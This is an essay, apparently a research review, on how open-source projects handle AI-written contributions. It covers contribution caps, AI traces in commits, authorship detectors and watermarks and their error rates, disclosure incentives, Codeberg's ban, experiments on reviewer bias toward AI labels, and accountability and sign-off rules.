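Some projects try to reduce the number of submissions before anyone reads them. GitHub now lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, or switch pull requests off entirely. Other projects, such as the terminal program Ghostty, require someone they already trust to vouch for new contributors before they can submit anything. Others want every change to address an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) that the maintainers have accepted or assigned to that contributor. At Nettacker,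 a security-testing tool, a bot closed a pull request because the issue it addressed was assigned to someone else.

A cap is the gentlest of these for newcomers, since a real beginner seldom has several changes open at once. It would also have stopped few of the 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. Those came from 1,074 people, at least half of whom had sent only one. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per person across all 76 projects would have let 1,074 through. A real cap is much looser, because it counts only the pull requests open in one project, and maintainers often close slop within hours. It would mainly restrain the few heavy senders, one of whom had 52 flagged pull requests.

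Requiring a link to an issue wouldn't do much either, because two-thirds of the flagged pull requests already had one. Requiring maintainers to accept the issue first would screen out many of the pointless and speculative changes, and a newcomer can meet that condition without knowing anybody. But it would delay contributions and take some of the maintainers' time, since they would have to judge proposals as well as code. It would also move some of the screening to the issue list, where people can post AI-written text just as easily.

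Vouching blocks nearly all newcomers, good and bad, because nobody in the project knows them yet. In the short term, the project may lose little. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. The greater harm comes later, because a project that admits fewer beginners has fewer people who could replace a maintainer who leaves. For a project with only one or two maintainers, that could matter more than a few lost fixes.

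The surge in AI contributions may already be hurting newcomers. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, Afroz and colleagues modelled what would have happened in 294 projects without the surge, and estimated that it lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by about 18%. That estimate doesn't separate careless newcomers from careful ones, and if most of the extra submissions were bad, good reviewing would lower the rate too. But earlier work suggests that rejection has a lasting effect, since about 30% of surveyed contributors whose changes had been rejected said the experience put them off.

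When deciding whether to trust an AI-assisted change from a newcomer, respondents to the survey cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about their profile alone. This suggests a fairer standard than reputation, since a beginner can fix a failing test or explain a choice on the first day but can't produce a long record of past contributions. A project that turns people away for having a new account never gives them the chance to take part in a review. Transformers goes further by barring generative AI from first contributions, when a newcomer may need the most help.

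Newcomers can also lose the teaching they get from code review, though no rule mentions this. Reviewers have long put up with weak first attempts partly because explaining the faults teaches somebody who may come back. More than a quarter of those who described a change in how they communicate said that their reviews of AI-written work had become blunter and taught less. One had "stopped writing long educational comments for PRs that look like unmodified AI output", but still helps newcomers who first show that they understand their change. A beginner who wrote every line by hand could miss out on those comments if the reviewer mistakes the code for AI output.

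## Whether anyone can tell that an AI wrote the code

A maintainer who wants to apply the authorship rule first has to find out who wrote the code. They can look for traces that AI tools leave in a project's records, run software that classifies the code itself, or read the code and judge for themselves. These methods all work best when the contributor isn't hiding their use of AI.

### Traces in the project's records

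Khosravani and Mockus looked for four kinds of trace in their June 2026 census. Some agents commit under a bot account with its own name and email address. Others add a line to the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. A project may also contain a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which shows that someone set up the tool but not what the tool wrote.

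Searching for only one kind of trace misses much of the AI use. The bot account identified only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits in the census, and commit messages identified the rest. Aider left configuration files in only four projects, but the name suffix identified 25,215 commits. GitHub Copilot left configuration files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Even the total for Claude Code is a lower bound, because a developer who deletes the agent's line from the commit message may leave no trace.

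Routine merging can also remove evidence that an AI wrote the code. Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, and the agent's name can disappear in the process. A separate dataset contains 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies from popular or well-known projects and organisations. Some of these policies require a line such as "Assisted-by" in the commit message, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default. Complying with such a ban makes the AI's involvement harder to detect.

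When a trace is present, it is usually genuine. Khosravani and Mockus checked 184 bot-account commits by hand and found none misattributed. Message signatures were correct 75% of the time in the older data and about 90% in the newer. Author-name matches were correct 79% of the time in the older data and 87% in the newer, and some of the errors came from human programmers named Claude. A genuine trace doesn't show how much the AI wrote. In 7 of 146 commits with a genuine message signature, a person had written the commit and credited the agent as co-author.

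### How classifiers read code

Without traces, a classifier can use only the code. One approach is to measure how predictable the code is to a language model, which reads a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Models write by choosing probable tokens, so their output should be more predictable to another model than human writing is.

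That assumption fails for current AI-written code. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors based on it, using files written by GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, each detector caught fewer than 1% of the AI-written files on average, no better than flagging files at random. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) similarly found that seven detectors built for prose did badly on code.

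Xu and colleagues' own detector compares two predictions. They trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files, and scored each token as

score = log(probability from the AI-trained copy) − log(probability from the human-trained copy)

A token that any programmer would write gets a high probability from both copies, so its score is near zero. The remaining scores reflect slight differences in habit. The simplest version of the detector averages the scores and flags a file if the AI-trained copy gives the tokens a probability at least about 1% higher, on average, than the other copy does. Another version also judges the file in blocks of eight lines.

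The table shows what share of AI-written or partly AI-written files the block version caught while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written files. DroidDetect, from *Droid* (2025), was the strongest competing detector that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data.

| How the file was made | Block version | DroidDetect |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification, by models used in training | 74% | 68% |
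| Written from a specification, by models absent from training | 83% | 64% |
| Rewritten in full by a model that had the human original | 66% | 57% |
| Human-written file reorganised by a model | 31% | 20% |
| Human-written beginning, completed by a model | 26% | 5% |
| Human-written file with gaps filled by a model | 11% | 3% |

The block version caught most files written entirely by AI and did even better on models that were new to it, so current models probably share many habits. It did much worse on files that mixed human and AI code, which are common when an agent edits an established project. Mixed files contain less AI code to detect, and a model filling a gap tends to copy the names and layout around it. The detector caught 11% of files in which AI had written less than a fifth of the lines, compared with 48% of those in which AI had written at least four-fifths.

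Nobody in this test edited the AI-written code to hide its origin. Deleting the comments would make it much harder to detect, since the simplest version's average catch rate fell from 47% to 21% without them. Mao and colleagues also found more comments in AI-written files, but little difference on most of the 77 measures they compared. However, they collected their AI-written code by searching for comments that credited an AI, so those files were bound to contain comments.

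### Unfamiliar code

Classifiers can look nearly perfect on code that resembles their training data. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a macro F1 score of 0.994 out of 1 on 100,000 samples set aside for validation. Macro F1 averages a detector's performance on AI-written and human-written code, so a detector can't score high by labeling everything AI.

In *AICD Bench* (2026), Orel, Azizov and colleagues trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++. The detectors averaged 0.63 on more puzzles in those languages and 0.42 on puzzles in other languages. On research code and general-purpose software, they averaged about 0.20, even in the languages they had trained on. Across the whole test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing, which scored 0.46. Asking a chatbot worked better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.62. *MultiAIGCD* (2025)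 also found that detectors did worse on languages missing from their training, especially Go.

Xu and colleagues' detector also does poorly on code from a collection it wasn't trained on. On the collection from *Droid*, one version caught 14.5% of the AI-written files while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. After training on examples from that collection, it caught 94%. A maintainer can't easily retrain it this way, because that would require a large set of past contributions whose authorship was known.

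### What a false positive means for a project

When the detectors in AICD Bench made mistakes, they tended to label human-written code as AI. They all mislabeled some of the same human-written samples, but there was no AI-written sample that they all mislabeled. In another test, which had separate categories for mixed code and for AI code disguised as human, the best detector put 23% of the human-written code in one of the AI categories.

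Xu and colleagues' detector did far better. Its block version wrongly flagged 0.72% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when AI wrote little code. The rate was 0.3% for Python and 3.5% for Dart, a language used mainly for apps, although the Dart figure represents only nine flagged files.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, many of the detector's flags can be wrong if most submissions are human-written. Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests that each change one file, and 50 of them contain AI-written code. The detector wrongly flags about 10 of the 950 human-written ones. If AI wrote the whole file in each of the other 50, the detector catches about 37, so roughly one flag in five is wrong. If AI only filled gaps in human code, it catches about 6, so about 10 of the 16 flags are wrong.

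Larger pull requests make false accusations more likely. If each one changes ten files and the maintainer treats a single flagged file as proof, the chance of wrongly accusing a human author is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, assuming the errors are independent. The maintainer would then accuse about 91 people wrongly and at most 50 correctly.

If half of the 1,000 one-file submissions were entirely AI-written, only about one flag in 75 would be wrong. A ban that reduces the share of AI-written submissions therefore makes each flag less reliable.

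Highlighting the suspicious lines wouldn't give the maintainer much better proof. When Xu and colleagues ran their detector line by line on the older files, it wrongly flagged 17% of the lines.

### Watermarks

A model's developer could make detection easier by hiding a statistical mark in the output. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and nudges the model towards the green ones. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens, which should make up about half of human writing and a larger share of the model's output.

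Suppose a passage has 400 tokens and the nudge makes 75% of them green. That gives 300 green tokens. Human passages of that length would average 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so this passage is ten standard deviations above the human average, which would practically never happen by chance.

The nudge works only where the model has a choice between tokens. Code offers fewer such choices than prose, because brackets have to close, a variable needs the same name each time, and calls to existing functions have to match their definitions. If only one token in five is free in a 400-token passage, 60 of the 80 free tokens are green, along with about 160 of the other 320 by chance. That total of 220 is two standard deviations above the human average, and about one in forty human-written passages would reach it. The code would have to be 25 times as long for the evidence to be as strong as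 in the first example. The typical pull request that maintainers labelled as slop changed only 37 lines, which might be around 400 tokens.

Many of the free choices are also in comments and the names of new variables, which a contributor can change without affecting how the program runs. And a watermark requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the watermark.

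### Recognition by eye

Programmers don't always notice AI-written code, even when it contains strange mistakes. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair faulty code from GitHub Copilot in three Java projects. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised.

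Some of the clues were fairly strong. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given a lion feathers. In another task, it had written the expected answers to the examples directly into the program instead of calculating them. In interviews, participants called some of these mistakes ridiculous, but most of those who hadn't been told about Copilot didn't conclude that an AI was responsible.

Tang and colleagues tested whether people notice AI-written code when nobody has raised the question. A suspicious maintainer would probably do better, and would also know the contributor's history and how they answered questions. But participants weren't asked to pick out AI-written code from similar human-written code, so the study can't show how often suspicious readers wrongly accuse people. Newer models may also make fewer of the odd mistakes that would reveal AI authorship.

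### When honesty leads to rejection

The simplest way to learn that an AI wrote a change is for the contributor to say so. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of the policies they studied require contributors to disclose AI use, while 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), many projects that require disclosure say they want to know how closely to review a change, not to police people's tools.

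Contributors have little reason to disclose AI use if disclosure means rejection. Suppose someone has used AI to fill gaps in a file and has checked the result carefully, and the code would have a 70% chance of being merged on its merits. Under a ban, disclosing the AI use reduces that chance to zero. If they say nothing and the project has an 11% chance of detecting it, the code still has a 62% chance of being merged.

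Suppose the project accepts AI-written code but reviews it more strictly, so that the chance of a merge after disclosure is 60%. Hiding the AI use raises that chance by only two percentage points and risks a penalty. Many projects threaten penalties. Banning or blocking users made up 20.8% of the 188 measures against AI slop that Hora and colleagues counted, and some projects publicly name offenders. Harsher penalties give people more reason to be honest, but they also do more harm to anyone wrongly accused.

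A ban therefore most easily catches people who read the policy and answer honestly, or who leave in the line the agent added to the commit message. Someone who lies and removes the traces has a good chance of getting through.

Contributors disclosed AI use in only 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. That figure doesn't show how many of the others deliberately hid it, because many projects never asked.

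There also seems to be no study comparing disclosure before and after a project changed its policy. The claim that bans lead people to hide their AI use is plausible, but it rests mainly on the argument about incentives. Researchers have had little time to test it, since 84 of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026.

### Codeberg's ban

Codeberg, a nonprofit host for open-source projects, shows how hard a ban can be to apply. In July 2026 its members voted 358 to 144 for new restrictions on AI-written projects, according to Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons*. The new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code" written by generative AI tools.

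In *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, Borisov points out that Codeberg's terms make no exception for code a person has reviewed. The terms also don't explain how Codeberg will decide whether AI wrote most of a project. Open Source For You describes the ban as covering only code without human oversight, but the wording Borisov quotes supports the stricter reading. Open Source For You adds that moderators will decide case by case, with help from users who flag projects.

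The moderators will still need evidence. A CLAUDE.md file shows that somebody set up Claude Code, but 36% of the projects with Claude configuration files in the latest data from Khosravani and Mockus had no commits with a Claude signature. Claude's name on 60% of a project's commits wouldn't show that it wrote 60% of the current code. Owners who have heavily rewritten a model's draft may not know whether their project is "mostly" AI-written. Users will find it easiest to flag the owners who left the agent's signature in place.

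### Rules that nobody can enforce

Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule may change behaviour even if nobody can enforce it. Open-source projects already rely on promises they can't fully check. Contributors who sign the Developer Certificate of Origin take responsibility for stating that they have the right to submit their code, though maintainers rarely know for sure that they do. A ban on AI-written code could similarly deter many people from sending it. It also gives maintainers a published reason to close a pull request without a long argument.

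This reply is convincing if the goal is to receive less AI-written code, but whether the code gets better depends on who obeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would each send one AI-written change. Sixty are careful, and 20% of their changes are defective. The other 40 are careless, and 80% of theirs are defective. The project would receive 44 defective changes and 56 good ones.

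Now suppose a ban persuades three-quarters of the careful people to stay away, but only a quarter of the careless ones. The remaining 15 careful and 30 careless people send 27 defective changes and 18 good ones, none of them labeled as AI-written. The project receives 17 fewer defective changes but also 38 fewer good ones, and the defective share of the AI-written changes rises from 44% to 60%. If careful and careless people were equally likely to obey, the share would stay at 44%.

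A project that objects to AI-written code in principle may not mind losing those 38 good changes, but one that only wants better code could choose a norm that lets careful people keep contributing. About two-thirds of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied require a high level of human involvement, such as testing and understanding the change. A maintainer can ask contributors about both without knowing who wrote the code.

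## What an AI label does to the reviewer

When a contributor discloses that they used AI, the project can show this to reviewers with an AI label, which may be a tag, a line in the commit message or a sentence in the description. The label can prejudice reviewers, so that they rate the same code, or its author, lower than they would have without it. This can lead the project to reject good changes. The label can also make reviewers read for longer or look for different mistakes, and the extra attention can catch bad changes.

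A low acceptance rate for AI-labelled changes could come from the label or from worse code, and project records can't separate the two. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that studies disagree about whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's, even though many of the studies use the same dataset. To isolate the label's effect, researchers show people the same code and vary only what they say about its author.

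### Lower ratings for the same code

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, describe several earlier experiments of this kind. In one from 2020, before language models were writing code, Huang and colleagues scanned students' brains while they reviewed changes supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's changes less often. Rahman and colleagues add that there were only 37 students and that the effect was small. The machine was an automated repair tool working alone, with no person responsible for the code.

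In an experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. They rated those engineers 0.46 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had adopted it.

Those ratings were of the person, not the code. A good function is weaker evidence of its author's skill if a model helped write it, so a reviewer could reasonably think a little less of the author without thinking any less of the code. But reviewers who use AI could reason the same way, and they showed practically no penalty, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

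Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether a label could change a decision people had already made. They analysed the answers of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant studied four real security flaws and, for each one, chose between two patches that had passed the relevant tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches, but the researchers then claimed that a person had written one of the two and an AI the other, and let the participant choose again.

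Participants abandoned their first choice 17.2% of the time when the researchers said an AI had written it, and 6.5% of the time when they said a person had. The label changed about one choice in nine. Having to choose again may have encouraged participants to switch, but they had to do so under both labels, so this can't explain the gap unless they guessed that the researchers expected them to prefer the human patch. Some participants justified their decision by saying that humans know the system better, although they knew nothing about the supposed human author.

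The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, so they showed no prejudice. But 28 cases are too few to show that professionals differ from students. The students abandoned an "AI" patch 19% of the time, and if the professionals had the same tendency, they would still have switched in two or fewer of 28 cases about 8% of the time by chance.

In a larger experiment, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying both the label and the complexity of the code. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A project that wants to keep bugs out may therefore benefit more from asking for simpler changes than from asking who wrote them.

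### No AI penalty at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece had a fictional author, either a junior "Level 1" engineer or a senior "Principal" one. The commit message ended with a sentence that either disclosed AI assistance or said that the author had used no AI. The researchers randomly varied the author and the final sentence for each piece.

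The AI sentence made no detectable difference to any of the ratings, or to how many comments the engineers left. On the rating of the author's competence, the estimated penalty was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval running from a penalty of 0.130 to a bonus of 0.061. The junior title, by contrast, lowered that rating by 0.178 and the rating of the code by 0.148. (Each fictional name always went with the same title, so the names could have contributed a little.)

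The result is good evidence against a large AI penalty among these engineers, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the interval includes a penalty almost three-quarters as large as the one for being junior.

The label was also easy to miss. It was a single sentence in the commit message, with no icon or highlighting, while the author's title appeared beside their name and photo at the top of the page. The title's clear effect therefore doesn't show that participants read the label. Some did, since 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labelled reviews mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. But the researchers did not ask every participant whether they had seen the label.

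Gai and colleagues' result would come to a penalty of 0.28 standard deviations on the same scale. Butler and colleagues' interval comfortably rules out a penalty that large if all the reviewers noticed the sentence. If only half did, the penalty among those who noticed it could be as large as 0.26 standard deviations, which is close to Gai and colleagues' result.

These engineers were also unusually familiar with AI. All but 2.2% used it to generate code, and 81% used it in their own reviews. Their employer, which sells AI coding tools, ran the study, so they may have been reluctant to mark colleagues down for using AI. The label also described AI as an assistant to a named engineer, so these reviewers were in a very different position from an open-source maintainer who receives an agent's work from a stranger.

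The makeup of the workforce may be enough to explain why this result differs from the Chinese one. If 2.2% of reviewers applied a penalty of 0.46 and the rest applied one of 0.02, the average would be about 0.03, far too small for this experiment to detect. If this explanation is right, the AI penalty will fade as more programmers use AI.

That prediction assumes that using AI changes people's minds about it. Perhaps people who already distrust AI avoid using it, in which case they could keep their prejudice even after an employer makes them use it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) are more pessimistic. In their thirteen experiments, which covered work from analytics to creative writing, people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use, even when the AI had only proofread the work. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

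### Longer looks and better repairs

A reviewer can give labelled and unlabelled code the same rating and still read them differently. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to record how 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects, and the researchers had planted faults in it. Some passages appeared under a highlighted notice that a fictional chatbot, CodeForgeAI, had generated them, along with the prompt it had supposedly received. Other participants saw the same passages without the notice.

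Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line passage that usually took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more, or 60%, on a complicated 25-line passage. The label made no real difference on very short or simple passages.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change jump length, so the researchers conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

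That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. Someone who pauses for longer on a difficult condition may be thinking harder about it, even if their eyes then move on by the usual distance. The researchers didn't count how many faults people found, so we can't tell from their study whether the extra time was useful. Suspicion also may not have caused all of it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check whether the chatbot had done what it was asked.

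In interviews, a game developer described how the label could change their reading of odd-looking code. If a person had taken the trouble to write something strangely complex, the developer assumed there was a reason for it, but the same complexity in an AI-written function just looked strange. This is reasonable if complexity takes a person effort and a model almost none, but it could also lead a reviewer to delete a check that was there for a good reason.

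In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants repaired faulty code written by Copilot. Those who had been told that an AI wrote it fixed 58% of the bugs on average, compared with 45% for the others. Knowing that an AI wrote the code helped with eight of the twelve bugs, made no difference to three and made one harder to fix.

The people who knew the code was AI-generated also reported more effort and looked at the screen for about 254 seconds per task, compared with 207 for the others. They spent 23% more time looking and repaired 29% more bugs. These increases are so similar that the label may have helped mainly by getting people to spend longer on the task. If so, a warning that had nothing to do with AI, such as "this code has failed before", might have worked just as well.

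Every piece of code in that experiment was faulty, so suspicion was always justified. A maintainer's queue also contains good AI-written code, and time spent doubting it is wasted. The gain in repairs was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), with 14 people in each group. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that an AI label can help people deal with bad code, and a reason not to remove labels just because they might cause prejudice.

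### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe a much stronger reaction than most of the experiments found. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written ones more. The table compares their answers for AI-written and human-written changes. The last two rows are about a change that is probably fine but that the reviewer doesn't have time to verify fully.

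| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases is usually enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains, approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains, block the change until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

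Reviewers reported making about three kinds of check on average for both human-written and AI-written code, but they chose different ones. For complicated logic, 53% sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning, while only 15% would rely on an AI's output because it passed the tests. The share who would rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it was 11% for human-written code and 21% for AI-written code.

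The survey asked a different question from the experiments, so these answers don't contradict them. An experiment holds the code constant, while a practitioner who thinks about "AI-written pull requests" remembers real ones, which may have been larger, worse or harder to discuss with the person who sent them. Of the 225 people who answered an open question about this, 158 said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Their most common reason was that the AI had missed something about the project, such as an earlier decision or an undocumented constraint. If they are right, their lower trust is at least partly justified.

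The reaction also depends on the kind of change. Rahman and colleagues found less reluctance towards AI-written tests than towards AI-written refactors. For refactors, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version than a person's, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The fixed order of the questions may exaggerate all of these differences.

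Reviewers can also be wrong about how they review, even when they sincerely claim to ignore the author. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements were no more fine-grained. Twenty of the 32 said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, yet they still tended to glance at the labelled passages or the prompt. Butler and colleagues mention an older experiment in which every participant looked at the profile pictures on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so.

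The survey also found little evidence that familiarity removes distrust. Practitioners who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests were only slightly less distrustful of them, and the pattern was too weak to be sure of. But reviewing other people's AI-written changes differs from using AI yourself, and someone who mostly sees careless submissions may reasonably become more suspicious with experience.

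### Approving too easily

Reviewers can also trust AI-written code too much and approve it after barely reading it. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for a related habit of monitoring a machine less closely once it has usually been right. Clean formatting and a confident description can have a similar effect, because they make code look as though someone has checked it.

Often nobody has read an AI-written change closely before it reaches the reviewer, even if the reviewer assumes the author has. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about their own use of AI. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and almost all had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in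 it.

Overwork is a simpler explanation for shallow reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers said that AI had brought more and larger pull requests, some submitted with too little care, and that the load led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI tools to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up.

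Of the 322 people asked, 71% said they now concentrated more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This makes sense if other tools catch the small mistakes, but some small mistakes are serious. The flaw in Copilot's greeting page, for example, was one missing step, which a reviewer thinking about the overall design could easily overlook.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, examined whether agents were responsible for looser reviewing. The study compared 669 developers in 103 projects, before and after the projects adopted coding agents, with 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Both groups showed the same apparent signs of complacency, with reviews becoming faster, less detailed and more permissive.

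This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the approval rate rises by 10 percentage points in projects that adopt agents and by 9 points in projects that don't. The method attributes 9 points to a general trend and only the remaining point to the agents. Using this method, Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the looser reviews better than agents do.

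The comparison works only if the other projects show what would have happened without AI. As the searches for traces of AI showed, a project with no visible agent activity may still contain plenty of undeclared AI-written code, and its reviewers may use AI heavily in other projects. The method would then subtract part of AI's effect along with the effects of everything else. Awan's results are therefore better evidence that a project's own use of agents isn't the cause than that AI in general isn't.

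The study also found that, only in the projects with agents, developers tested slightly more and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Awan sees no sign here that developers were making less effort. The extra testing supports that view, but the longer descriptions may not, if models wrote them.

If reviewing has become looser for all code, an AI label can't be the main reason. Labels may slow the trend by reminding a tired reviewer that no one else might have read the change yet. Neither Awan nor Newman and colleagues tested this. The experiments on labels each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people still respond to a label after seeing it on hundreds of changes.

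### When a label helps

An AI label gives a change little extra attention if most other changes have one too. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed number of hours for 100 changes and spends 23% more time on each labelled change than on an unlabelled one, the difference in looking time that Tang and colleagues measured. If 10 changes have a label, each of them gets about 20% more time than it would without labels, and each of the others gets about 2% less. If 90 have a label, roughly the share at the company that He and colleagues studied, each labelled change gains only about 2%, and each unlabelled one loses 17%. The main effect is then that the reviewer hurries through the human-written code, which may be just as faulty.

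A label for the whole pull request is too coarse if a model wrote one function and a person wrote the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a label hides this mixture and any later human repairs, and doesn't verify anything by itself. It advises teams to decide first which review decision the label should influence. For example, a team that wants reviewers to check generated database code more closely could mark only that code.

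Reviewers seem to want this kind of detail. When Rahman and colleagues asked what would make reviewing an AI-written change more efficient, 36% chose a summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited. The prompt can also help, because the reviewer can compare it with the code. One of Khojah and colleagues' participants noticed that the code didn't match its prompt and asked the author which was intended. That question could uncover a real misunderstanding that a reviewer couldn't find from the label "AI-generated" alone.

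A label can improve a review only if the reviewer sees it before or during the reading. Once someone has read and tested a change, the label adds little to what they know about its quality, but it can still change their verdict, as happened in Iannone and colleagues' study. A project could reduce that risk by asking reviewers who reject a change on quality grounds to identify a fault in the code or a specific missing check.

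The most useful label would also tell the reviewer where to start. For example, a contributor could write, "A model generated the function that passes a user's text to the operating system, and nobody has tested it with hostile input."

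## Reasons to refuse AI-written code whatever its quality

Some projects would reject an AI-written change even if it fixed a real bug, fit the project's style, passed every test and had no faults. They might want a person who can answer for the code, worry about its copyright, use review to train future maintainers, or object to how companies make and sell the models. A better model can settle worries about bugs, but it may do little about these other concerns.

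Few projects refuse AI-written code solely for reasons unrelated to its quality. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* covers about 86 organisations and rates how strongly each policy stresses quality, copyright and ethics. Most policies put code quality and reviewers' workload ahead of legal risk. The ratings are the analyst firm's own judgments, but they suggest that many restrictions would lose some of their support if AI-written submissions became reliably good.

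### Someone to answer for the code

The maintainers of Godot, an open-source game engine, tightened their AI rules in June 2026 partly because, they wrote, "AI cannot take responsibility". If a change breaks somebody's game six months later, they want to ask its author what the code was meant to do, and preferably have the author fix it. They don't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it.

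*To Ban or not to Ban?* quotes other maintainers with the same complaint. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that looks for mistakes in programs, don't want code review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". The maintainers of CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, warn contributors that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer" when a reviewer asks about a change.

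The best reply is that all this concerns the person who submits the code, who can meet the demand even if an AI wrote it, as Collina did with the virtual file system for Node.js. CloudNativePG draws the same conclusion. It doesn't ban AI, but it holds the human contributor solely responsible for the whole change.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, provided a test case in October 2026 with a set of patches for an old bottleneck that appears when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under Torvalds's direction. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two tasks run in a certain order. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, a kernel developer who had already worked on the bottleneck.

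The code had a fault and its first author moved on, but someone competent was responsible for it throughout. Many handwritten patches have less support, because volunteers often disappear after a merge.

Better models weaken this argument somewhat, because working code needs fewer repairs and a maintainer who can use a model to trace faults in a contributor's code depends less on the contributor. But they also strengthen it. When models produced broken drafts, contributors had to learn something about the project to get a draft working. With a good model they can skip that, which makes a promise to take responsibility for the code harder to check, though just as reasonable to ask for.

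Accountability is a much stronger reason to refuse changes from unsupervised agents than from people who use AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, quote the policy of uv, a tool for installing Python packages. The project welcomes AI-assisted code but bars autonomous agents. Of the 118 policies in the study, 88 require a person to oversee the contribution. Someone who has read a flawless patch and can explain it meets that requirement, so accountability alone doesn't justify refusing the patch.

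### Copyright and the sign-off line

Many projects ask contributors to end each commit with "Signed-off-by:" and their name and email address. QEMU's *Code provenance* explains that this line certifies compliance with the Developer Certificate of Origin. (QEMU is a program that imitates one computer's hardware on another.)

The certificate gives contributors three ways to comply:

- (a) They created the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
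- (b) They based it on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it.
- (c) Somebody else who certified one of these gave them the change, and they haven't modified it.

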